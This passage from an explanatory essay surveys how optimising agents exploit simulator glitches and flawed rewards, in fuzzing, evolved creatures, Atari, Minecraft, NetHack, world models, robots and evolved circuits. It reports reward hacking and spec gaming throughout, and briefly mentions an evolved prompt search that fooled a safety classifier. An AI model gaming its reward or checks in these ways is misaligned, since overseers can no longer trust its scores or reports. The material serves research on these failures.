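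These studies and the altered Java runs qualify Dijkstra's claim. A tiny change can have drastic consequences, but in many programs it usually doesn't affect the result.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing changes a program's input instead of its code or memory, so it is closer to what an agent does when it tries a slightly different action. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) recounts that the original study came after line noise during remote logins caused accidental crashes. Barton Miller and colleagues then deliberately fed random characters to 88 Unix programs. *Raise or Check?* (2026), by Kato, Shirai and colleagues, reports that more than 24% of the programs crashed.

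A modern fuzzer usually starts from valid inputs, changes them at random and runs the program on the results. Extra instructions in the program record which parts of the code each input reaches, called its coverage. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further.

If a program crashes only on one particular sequence of four bytes, a blind search needs about 4.3 billion tries on average to find it. But if the program checks the bytes in order and runs new code after each correct one, a fuzzer can use coverage to find them one at a time. A fuzzer that replaces one random byte per try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next byte right, so it needs about 4,100 tries on average for all four. Coverage gives it the same kind of clue that running time gave the searcher in the 64-bit example. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, the fuzzer loses that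 clue and has to search blindly again.

Shafique and colleagues compared the two approaches on the human-written and AI-written versions of their ten utilities. The blind search used 4,280 random test cases, about 12 gigabytes in all, and the guided search used AFL++, a popular coverage-guided fuzzer. Together they found 24 distinct failures. AFL++ found 17 and the blind search found 11, with four in common. Three of the failures found by the blind search were in `less`, which the researchers could not test with AFL++.

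Some of the failing inputs were very close to ordinary ones. A file-transfer program had a command that took two file-name patterns separated by a space, and the program crashed if the user typed a tab instead. In a widely used text-search library, each extra consecutive plus sign in a pattern could double the memory needed, and 27 in a row could require more than 100 gigabytes.

The largest public record comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. By May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues collected 72,660 reports from the service's public tracker for *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), and 56,173 of them were marked as fixed.

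Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day and had found just over 1,000 bugs in its first five months. If it had run at that rate throughout, it would have tried about 1.5 trillion inputs for every bug. Failing inputs were probably more common than this suggests, because many different inputs can trigger the same bug. Only 264 of the bugs were potential security vulnerabilities, so most of the failures may have been of little use to an attacker.

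Even guided search can be slow. Kato and colleagues cite a median of 324 days between the introduction of a bug and its fix, although developers typically fixed bugs within two days of detection. Shirai and colleagues found that many bugs were older than the project's enrolment in the service, so slow search does not explain the whole delay. But earlier work they cite found that coverage grows roughly logarithmically, so each further gain takes longer than the last.

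### Typical neighbours and the best neighbour

The experiments on code, values in running programs, and bits measure what typically happens after a small change, but an optimiser searches for the best change, which may be nothing like the typical one.

Suppose a game allows a million slight variations on some action. All but one score 100 points, and the other one triggers a glitch worth 1,000,000. The average score is about 101. A researcher who tries a thousand variations at random has a 99.9% chance of seeing only scores of 100, and might reasonably call the game robust. An agent that tries all million will find the glitch, and if the game is deterministic, it can score 1,000,000 every time by repeating that action.

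Even large random samples are likely to miss very rare effects. *FlipTracker* chose its sample sizes to estimate the frequency of outcomes to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, which takes about 1,070 flips. If one flip in 100,000 had an extraordinary effect, about 99% of samples that size would not include such a flip. Without a known, modest Lipschitz constant, the largest possible effect could be almost any size, even if every result in the sample is ordinary.

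Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, then generated 5,000 edited versions of each program that still passed the original tests. By chance, 207 of the 55,000 versions also repaired a planted bug. Seven of the programs had the same robustness to source-code edits, 33.3%, but their numbers of repairing versions were 40, 14, 8, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Robustness therefore did not indicate which of these seven had many useful neighbours. The comparison is only suggestive, because five bugs per program is a small sample and it is odd that such different programs had identical scores.

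A search for particular effects will also find different things from one that makes changes blindly, and even two deliberate searches can differ in what they find. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared a fuzzer with a language-model system on the same software. The vulnerabilities reported by the two systems overlapped by only 25%, though further experiments suggested that the overlap was probably nearer 60%.

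Robustness to small changes can even make it easier to reach a better solution far from the starting point. Schulte and colleagues edited a sorting program repeatedly, keeping only versions that still passed its tests, and reached one 250 edits away from the original. Each harmless edit brought new programs within one edit's reach. An agent in a forgiving environment may be able to explore in the same way, moving far from ordinary behaviour without losing reward, whereas in a fragile environment most of its detours would end in a crash.

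## Experiments with learning agents in simulators

A simulator lets a learning agent try far more actions than it could with a physical machine. Some actions also earn rewards in a simulator that they would not earn under real physics, because of programming mistakes or the approximations that simulators use to calculate motion.

### A simulated spring that gains energy

Real objects move continuously, but a simulator moves simulated ones in short time steps. The simplest way to calculate each step, the explicit Euler method, assumes that an object's current velocity and acceleration stay constant until the next step.

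Consider a 1-kilogram weight bouncing on a spring without friction. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its velocity, and ω the frequency of the bouncing in radians per second (a full cycle is about 6.3 radians). The spring gives the weight an acceleration of −ω²x. If each step lasts h seconds, the method calculates

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The energy of the weight and the spring together is ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula and cancelling terms gives

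new energy = old energy × (1 + (ωh)²)

A real frictionless spring would keep the same energy forever. Durham University's *Harmonic motion* derives the same result for a pendulum and concludes that the Euler method is bound to fail at any step size. The reason can be seen on a graph of v against ωx, where the true motion follows a circle and a larger circle means more energy. The Euler method moves in a straight line along the tangent, so every step ends slightly outside the circle.

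The size of the error depends heavily on the frequency. The table shows the results after 1,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, or ten seconds of simulated time.

| Frequency (radians per second) | Energy multiplied at each step by | Energy multiplied after 1,000 steps by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0001 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.0009 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.0025 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 21,000 |

Someone testing the simulator with slow movements would probably miss the fault, because at 1 radian per second the weight's swing grows by only 5% in ten seconds. At 10 radians per second, it grows to 145 times its original size in the same time.

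Drag can hide the fault at low frequencies. If water removes 0.5% of the energy at each step, then below about 7 radians per second it removes more than the error adds, and the motion dies away as it should. Above that frequency the energy grows without limit, and at 10 radians per second it is about 140 times its starting value after 1,000 steps.

Shorter steps help but take more computing time. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the energy of the frictionless spring at 10 radians per second grows to only 2.7 times its starting value in ten seconds, but the simulator has to calculate ten times as many steps. A better remedy is to update the velocity first and use the new velocity to move the weight. This takes no extra computation, and the energy wobbles by up to about 10% at this frequency but does not keep growing.

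An agent rewarded for energy or speed can find this fault through gradual improvement, without luck. In the frictionless case, moving slightly faster always gains slightly more unphysical energy, so the agent's movements develop into frantic twitching.

### Creatures that evolved in faulty physics

This fault appeared in one of the best-known early experiments with simulated creatures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a population of designs, keep the ones that score best, and repeat the process over many generations.

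In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. His simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. When Sims selected creatures for swimming, some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring calculation predicts this, since the error grows with the square of the frequency. Sims later used a more accurate method that estimated the error in each step and adjusted the step's length.

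Other creatures exploited the way simulators handle collisions. A simulator typically checks for contact only at each step, so an object falling at 5 metres per second can move 5 centimetres into the floor during a step of 0.01 seconds. Many simulators then push the object out as if the floor were a stiff spring. A 1-kilogram object at that speed has 12.5 joules of kinetic energy, but a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre holds 125 joules when compressed by 5 centimetres. The floor can therefore return up to ten times the energy the object had on impact.

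Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that exploited this kind of error. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which sank into the ground between time steps. The resulting upward push made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers required a larger minimum size, increased the damping at the ground, and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

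Numbers too large for a simulator to store can also produce falsely good scores. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake an aircraft landing on a carrier without putting too much force on the plane or the pilot. The search produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately. Its controllers applied forces so large that they overflowed the memory set aside for them, so the simulator sometimes recorded zero force, which the scoring rule treated as an ideal landing. Unlike in the swimming case, a force slightly too small to overflow would have scored very badly.

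Some of the collected stories involve no glitch. Sims also scored land creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would do the same, so the fault was in the reward. Sims removed the advantage of height by letting each creature fall and settle before measuring its speed.

Fixing one fault in a model can expose another. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their energy model to rule this out, but the next results broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

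*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a similar problem with a commercial physics engine, which Taylor and Massey used to rebuild Sims's system in 1999 and 2000. Some creatures used forces too large for the engine to handle in steps of 0.05 seconds, and their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings and stopped the trial of any creature that caused too many. They also checked for impossibly high speeds. They thought such checks would be necessary with any physics engine then available, because an evolutionary search almost inevitably reaches the conditions that an engine handles badly.

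Faults of this kind still occur, and the score alone may not reveal them. In *EC surprising us again* (University of Tsukuba, 2026), a supervisor describes a student's experiment in evolving soft robots. The best score rose and levelled off as it would in a successful run. The supervisor asked for a video, which showed that the best robot had used a bug in the simulator to fly away.

### Exploits in games

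Learning agents have also exploited the rules that games add to physics. Dharna and colleagues recount a hide-and-seek experiment published in 2020, in which Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders got a head start. An early version of the playground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

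The seekers later learned to bring a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climb onto the box, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the software let agents push themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. A person standing on a real box can't drag it across a room this way, because every push on the box also pushes the person in the opposite direction.

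The hiders responded to the seekers' use of ramps with another unphysical exploit, forcing a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle. This seems to have needed more precision than box surfing, although Dharna and colleagues do not report how far the angle could vary.

The best candidate for an isolated payoff peak comes from Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. In 2018, researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to train agents that chose their moves based on screen pixels. One agent lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it. The agent earned points for killing the enemy, and a known bug kept it from losing a life, so it could repeat this until time ran out.

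Another agent found a bug that nobody had reported. After it completed the first level in a particular sequence, the cubes blinked and the game never moved on to the second level. The agent then kept gaining points as it wandered around. The previous best score for a learning program was about 24,000, and this agent scored nearly a million before reaching the 100,000-frame limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug either.

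The bug went unnoticed for decades and produced a score about 40 times the previous best, which strongly suggests that few ordinary sequences of moves trigger it. Showing that this score is an isolated peak would require altering the sequence one move at a time and recording which versions still work.

The StarCraft II agents that left their zone of control had an exploit that was much easier to find by chance, since they presumably could have left at many points. Dharna and colleagues add that the researchers saw the reward rising and thought the agents were learning to fight. The researchers discovered what was happening only when they watched the battles.

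In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to imitate human Minecraft players, then rewarded it for obtaining useful items. A mismatch between two parts of the software let an agent collect rewards for items it had not made. It could click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the game had filled in the ingredients. The item then appeared in the inventory and the reward function counted it, although the agent could not use it.

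This "phantom crafting" earned an early reward but blocked later ones, because the agent needed a real crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe. The researchers suspected this was the main reason the agent failed to progress. The problem did not occur when they started from a version trained more narrowly on the first few minutes of human games, in which players routinely make tables and simple tools.

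Dharna and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment with NetHack, a dungeon game controlled by typed commands. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained a reward model on a language model's judgments of what looked like progress, then used it to guide a reinforcement learning agent. The agent had to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts.

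However, the agent usually stayed on the first level. It hunted, killed and ate a creature called a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate. While a character hallucinates, every monster on the screen takes on a random new appearance each turn. The success check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it accepted any monster that looked like the Oracle.

The agent did not need to act precisely once the hallucination had begun. Suppose the game chose evenly among 400 appearances each turn and one monster stayed next to the agent. The chance of seeing the Oracle would be 0.25% in any one turn but about 39% over 200 turns. Randomness usually makes it harder to return to an isolated reward peak, but here it gave the agent repeated chances to see the Oracle.

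The collection by Dharna and colleagues, published in August 2026, gives little support to the hope that agents trained on human knowledge would avoid such tricks because they would share people's assumptions about how to play. In these last two cases, imitating people did not prevent phantom crafting, and a reward based on a language model's estimates of progress led to an exploit that earlier agents had not found.

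### Learned world models

Some simulators are neural networks trained on observations of an environment to predict what comes next, without hand-written rules of physics. An agent can train inside this learned world model, often with far fewer resources than in the original environment.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a predictive model of a version of the game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and another predicted how those numbers would change. A small controller then learned to dodge the fireballs by training entirely inside the predicted game.

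In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing. Some movements could even make a fireball disappear as it was forming. These movements did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the controller had access to the predicting network's internal state, like a player who can read the game's memory. They also pointed out that the network was likely to be wrong in situations unlike those in its training data, so an agent searching for high scores could find those situations and exploit them.

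A collision routine in a hand-written simulator may fail only when two corners touch in a certain way, whereas a learned model may be wrong about large groups of unfamiliar actions because it has never been corrected by experience outside its training data. No single line of code causes the learned model's errors.

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random. With very little randomness, the controller survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, roughly the same as random play. With more randomness, it survived for about 920 steps in the model and 1,090 in the real game. Adding still more shortened its survival in the real game. These results agree with the earlier calculation for an unsteady hand, in which noise lowers the average reward of a narrow peak more than a broad one.

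The same weakness affects learned models that score actions instead of predicting their effects. In 2024, Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a system that evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier scored how likely each answer was to be unsafe. Dharna and colleagues report that the search also found prompts so strange that the classifier misclassified safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced its scores with a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder to fool.

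### Exact replay and sticky actions

A deterministic simulator makes it much easier to assemble a long exploit. Suppose a game has 18 possible joystick inputs and an exploit requires a specific sequence of 50. There are 18⁵⁰ (about 6 × 10⁶²) possible sequences, far too many for a blind search. But if the score rises a little after each correct input, a program can replay the part it has already found and try all 18 inputs in the next position, much as a fuzzer builds an input one byte at a time, so it needs at most 900 tries. If the score doesn't rise until the fiftieth input, exact replay only helps the program collect the reward again after it has found the whole sequence.

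The Atari software that most researchers used in the mid-2010s was deterministic, so an agent could earn a high score by memorising a sequence of actions without learning to respond to the screen.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tested a simple remedy called sticky actions. At each frame, the game has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new input and repeating the previous one. The researchers compared two learning programs on five games, with and without sticky actions. The Brute built up successful input sequences and ignored the screen, while DQN, a reinforcement learning system, chose its inputs based on what the screen showed. Sticky actions reduced the Brute's scores sharply and DQN's much less.

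If a sequence needs a different input at every frame, each change has a 75% chance of happening on time. Ten changes in a row happen on time in about 5.6% of attempts, and 50 in a row do so in about one attempt in 1.8 million.

Sticky actions mainly delay inputs, so they do little to prevent exploits that still work a few frames late. If an agent holds an input for four frames, the chance that the game ignores it on all four is 0.4%. An agent that watches the screen can also wait and try again. Sticky actions would probably have done little to stop the NetHack agent, which could keep waiting for a monster to look like the Oracle, or the StarCraft agents, which only had to leave an area.

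The Q*bert case is harder to judge. Its agents reacted to the screen, and a hop from one cube to the next lasts for many frames, so a short delay might not matter. Agents could still trigger the bug under sticky actions if it depends only on the order of the hops, but they would trigger it much less often if it depends on exact timing.

Sticky actions are therefore best understood as a test of whether an agent has memorised a sequence of actions. They make control of a game somewhat imprecise, as physical movement is, but they do not remove the game's glitches.

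### When more capable agents switch to exploits

Agents can also switch suddenly from ordinary behaviour to an exploit as they become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic response, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards and separately measured how well the agents did what the designers wanted. They also varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger neural networks or training for longer.

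More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the intended task. In some cases, performance on the intended task dropped abruptly beyond a certain level of capability. In one simulation, cars joined a motorway from a side road, and the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, but larger ones learned to stop cars on the side road. This kept the motorway traffic moving fast and raised the average speed, even though the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

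These experiments involved flawed rewards rather than glitches. The simulated cars behaved as the programmers expected, and the same policy would stop real cars. The results are still relevant to glitches, because an agent may need a certain amount of skill before an exploit yields more reward than ordinary behaviour.

Suppose ordinary play earns 100 points, while a glitch earns 1,000 but requires 50 correct inputs in a row, and a single mistake earns nothing. An agent that gets each input right 95% of the time completes the sequence in 7.7% of attempts, so the glitch earns it 77 points on average and ordinary play is better. At 96% accuracy, the glitch averages 130 points and becomes the better choice. The agent's best average score rises only from 100 to 130, but its behaviour changes completely.

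A designer who tested only the less accurate agent would see no sign of the exploit. Testing agents at many levels of capability would help, but only up to the highest level tested.

The NetHack agent may be an example of such a threshold. Its researchers speculated that it found the yellow mold because it explored more effectively than earlier agents. Dharna and colleagues take this as a warning not to presume an environment free of exploits just because weaker agents have found none. The explanation is plausible, but to confirm it the researchers would need to vary only the agent's ability to explore.

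Greater capability can also make an exploit less attractive. In Minecraft, an agent that can reliably make a real pickaxe gets more reward later on than one that settles for a phantom table. Dharna and colleagues suggest that such an agent would learn to abandon phantom crafting. A more skilled agent therefore turns to an exploit only if it yields more reward than anything else the agent can do. An exploit such as the one in Q*bert, which yields about 40 times as much reward as normal play, would remain the best option for a long time as the agent improved.

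### How often agents find exploits

These cases don't show how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from about 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that could seem unsafe, so a researcher whose agent learned to walk normally had no reason to reply. Neither collection counts the training runs that produced no exploits.

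There is also a bias in the other direction, because people report only the exploits they notice. A flying robot is obvious on video, but an error in a simulation of a chemical process or a financial market may produce a high score without any visible oddity, and the researchers may publish the result as a success. It is unclear which bias is larger.

The collections are an even weaker guide to the difference between simulators and physical machines, because agents get many more attempts in simulators. Taylor and Massey typically tested 300 creatures per generation for 50 to 100 generations, with trials of up to 50 simulated seconds. A run took four to eight hours on an ordinary computer of the time. A single physical robot would need about 17 days of continuous movement for 30,000 trials of 50 seconds each, not counting repairs.

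Suppose that in both simulators and physical environments, one trial in a million leads to an exploit. Ten million simulated trials would produce about ten exploits, while 10,000 physical trials would have a 1% chance of producing any. A collection of stories would make simulators look far more exploitable, even though the rate per trial was the same. A fair comparison would need similar search methods, a record of every run, and a way to check successful runs for exploits that nobody had noticed.

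## The same kinds of search in the physical world

### The same agents in a simulator and on a robot

Researchers use Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, to train agents to navigate. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents that do well in Habitat also do well on a real robot. They trained nine agents to reach a point at a given distance and direction. At each step an agent could turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. The researchers put cardboard obstacles in a laboratory, scanned the room to make a simulated copy, and ran every agent along the same routes in the room and the copy.

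Under the settings of a 2019 public competition, nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulated room, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that real scores rose exactly in line with simulated ones.

One cause was that agents in Habitat slid along obstacles instead of stopping when they hit them. Many simulators and game engines work this way because it gives human players smooth control. The agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding around corners, but the real robot could not do this because its bump sensors made it stop on contact. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through a wall, so a path could look shorter than the shortest real route.

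Kadian and colleagues then switched sliding off in the simulated tests, without retraining the agents.

| Score | Correlation with real scores, sliding on | Correlation with real scores, sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |

The simulator ranked the nine agents by path efficiency, and it put 9 of the 36 possible pairs in the wrong order with sliding on and 5 with it off. The researchers chose the new settings because they worked best out of 22 combinations for these same nine agents, so the correlations would probably be a little lower for new agents.

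The paper also says that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but its robot tests showed a milder effect. The three agents trained with sliding on had average path efficiencies between 0.58 and 0.64, within the other six agents' range of 0.33 to 0.74. The exploit may have mattered less in a room with a few boxes. In simulated tests in scans of furnished buildings, switching sliding off reduced the three agents' efficiency by more than 40%, compared with 13% to 38% for the others. The other six had also trained with random errors in their movements, so sliding was not the only difference between the groups.

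An agent can presumably hit a wall at many different angles and still slide, so many similar actions work and training could discover the shortcut gradually. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that sliding is still on by default in Habitat, but that all but one of the navigation methods it surveys turn sliding off.

### A complete map of a robot's gaits

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) compared a simulator with reality more thoroughly, using a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. When an evolutionary algorithm chose the numbers in simulation, the best gait covered 1,294 millimetres on average in the simulator but only 411 on the real robot. The simulator modelled slipping feet poorly and was unreliable for unstable gaits, in which small errors grow.

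Only two numbers varied between gaits, so the researchers could map the whole range. They tried 5,500 gaits in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, whereas the real one was noisier and seemed to have only one. Some gaits scored well on both maps, but others near one corner scored well in simulation and very badly in reality.

This is unusually good evidence that there are fewer odd ways to score well in the physical world, because the simulator and the robot had the same number of trials. But it comes from one robot with a simple rhythmic gait. If the 5,500 gaits formed an even grid, neighbouring values were about 0.014 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers could have missed a peak narrower than that. The simulator's extra peaks were not especially high either, as the best distance on both maps was about 1,500 millimetres.

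Mouret and colleagues left the simulator as it was and designed their search to predict where it was wrong. Every 20 generations, they tested one gait on the real robot and measured how far its movement departed from the simulation. The search used about ten such tests to estimate the simulator's error for all the other gaits, then favoured gaits that combined a long simulated distance with a small estimated error. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that a gait found with this method covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality.

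### Noise that hides a simulator's errors

Another remedy is to make parts of the simulator random. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulations with different amounts of noise, then ran them on the real robot. The match between simulated and real behaviour depended on the amount of noise, and was very good when the noise was realistic.

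Jakobi later proposed hiding whatever a simulator models badly in an "envelope of noise". Suppose an ordinary gait scores 100, while a simulated robot can skate across the floor for a score of 500, but only if friction is below 0.3. With friction fixed at 0.25, skating is the better choice. If friction is instead set at random between 0.2 and 1 for each trial, skating works in one trial in eight. If it scores nothing in the others, it averages 62.5, so the ordinary gait is better. A trick that scored 1,000 under the same conditions would average 125 and still beat the ordinary gait.

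Jakobi's method adds randomness to the simulated physics rather than to the agent's control inputs, as sticky actions do, so the designer has to know which parts of the physics are unreliable. Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general way to choose what to randomise or by how much, which leaves researchers to adjust the simulator by hand.

The results from Habitat partly fit Jakobi's proposal. Kadian and colleagues trained agents with three types of vision, adding random errors to their movements. For each type, the agent trained with larger errors did better on the real robot than the one trained with errors half as large. However, the simulated tests predicted real performance best when they included no random errors. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the simulated errors did not match the robot's real ones.

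### Circuits that evolved on a real chip

A search in the physical world might find exploits of its own, even if exploits found in a simulator fail to transfer. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, ran such a search on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic units that a computer can rewire by sending it a string of bits. Thompson used 100 units, controlled by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell apart two tones of about 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second by producing a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

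An engineer would normally include a clock or timing components, but Thompson's circuits had neither. Each unit reacted in a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the tones it had to time. An evolutionary algorithm started from 50 random circuits, tested every candidate on the chip, and found one that appeared perfect after about 4,100 generations. Many people had thought the task was impossible.

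The chip's designers meant each unit to output a clear 0 or 1, but a unit is made of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, and the evolving circuits used these voltages. Only 32 of the 100 units in the final circuit affected how well it worked. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, add that the timing may have relied on parasitic capacitance, the small amount of charge that wires and transistors store as a side effect.

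The circuit therefore depended on behaviour that the chip's designers had not intended, although Thompson welcomed it. The search reached this behaviour gradually because Thompson scored each circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones, so even a slight difference raised the score slightly. Earlier experiments that checked only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold had failed.

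The circuit worked across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. Outside that range, at 23.5 °C and 43 °C, the output was sometimes briefly wrong. When Thompson loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

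Moving an evolved circuit to a different chip can disrupt it more. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a chosen rate, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. It produced nothing on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. A simpler oscillator the researchers designed by hand worked on all four chips, at frequencies that differed by at most 6%.

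Chips of the same model differ slightly in their delays and stored charge. Ordinary digital designs leave enough margin to tolerate these differences, but the evolutionary search did not reward such a margin, because every trial took place on one chip. Thompson proposed a solution similar to Jakobi's noise. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked under all these conditions would score well.

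### An oscillator that became a radio

Bird and Layzell describe a similar search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. The components were ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, and the target was 25,000 cycles per second. The score for any circuit above 60 cycles per second was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest of 20 frequency readings, f_min/f_max, rewards a steady wave. A wave that drifts between 24,000 and 26,000 cycles per second has a ratio of 0.92. The formula includes a because random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so the search could not get started without some reward for a strong signal, even a noisy one.

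Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The 20 readings covered only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

The reward was flawed because it did not check where the signal came from. But the trick also depended on signals from computers in the room, which the circuits amplified and the experimenters had not expected.

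Other circuits relied on nearby equipment. Some worked only while the oscilloscope displaying their output provided a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, but worked again after the experimenters reloaded them. Replacing the transistors in a typical successful oscillator with supposedly identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

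Searches like these can also work without transistors. Bird and Layzell recount that in 1958 Gordon Pask placed electrodes in a solution of iron salts, where threads of iron grew wherever the most current flowed. He supplied more current whenever the device behaved as he wanted, and within about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. *Evolution in Materio* reports a successful search for a tone discriminator in another material, though some attempts failed.

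### Physical faults inside computers

Software can also trigger physical faults in the computer that runs it. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, which leaks away unless the memory renews it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Each time a program reads one row of memory cells, it slightly disturbs the charge in the neighbouring rows. If it reads the same row hundreds of thousands of times before the next renewal, a bit in a neighbouring row may flip, even if the program has no permission to change it. In 2015, researchers at Google used this effect, called Rowhammer, to let an ordinary program take control of a computer's operating system.

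The charge in a memory cell drains a little with each read, but this has no effect until the charge falls below a threshold. The machine then treats the wrong bit as correct and preserves it, as Turing's account of discrete machines would predict. If that bit helps determine which program may use which memory, the attacker gains far more access than the energy involved would suggest, because conservation laws don't apply to access. A brief drop in supply voltage can similarly make a processor miscalculate or skip an instruction.

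The most vulnerable cells differ from one memory module to another, just as Thompson's chips differed. But an attacker's program can search for them automatically, at millions of reads a second.

### Robots that learned without a simulator

Reports of robots finding unintended solutions while learning directly in the physical world are scarcer than reports from simulators. In 2018, a Twitter user posting as Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarding it for moving quickly without triggering its bumper sensors. The network learned to drive backwards, because the Roomba had no bumper sensors at the back. This is an informal anecdote without published data, but the explanation requires only ordinary physics and a gap in sensor coverage.

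Dharna and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a flawed reward, in which a cleaning robot that aims to minimise visible clutter could hide things under tables or in the wrong cupboards. Neither this trick nor the Roomba's requires much precision. The Roomba could drive backwards at many speeds, and a cup can sit in many positions in a cupboard.

Whitley and colleagues' pulse circuit also benefited from a loose reward, which compared the number of pulses in one second with a target. The winning circuit produced the right number of pulses at irregular intervals, and its count later drifted from the target by up to 100 a second. Whitley and colleagues suggest that one second may have been too short a test to enforce a regular rhythm.

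Of the physical cases described here, only the evolved circuits and the memory faults clearly depended on unusual physical behaviour.

### The cost of a trial

A simulator that runs 10,000 trials a second finishes a million trials in 100 seconds, while a robot that completes one trial a minute needs 694 days of continuous operation.

| Search | Time per trial | Time for a million trials |
|---|---|---|
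| Fast simulator | 0.0001 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Thompson's chip | 5 seconds | 58 days |
| Mouret and colleagues' walking robot | 10 seconds, excluding resets | 116 days |
| Robot with one trial a minute | 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| Kadian and colleagues' robot | 6 minutes | 11 years |

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) says that a typical evolutionary run involves hundreds of thousands of trials. Reinforcement learning can need even more. Kadian and colleagues trained each of their agents for 500 million steps in simulation. Their robot took six minutes for every 200 steps, so it would have needed about 28 years to take that many.

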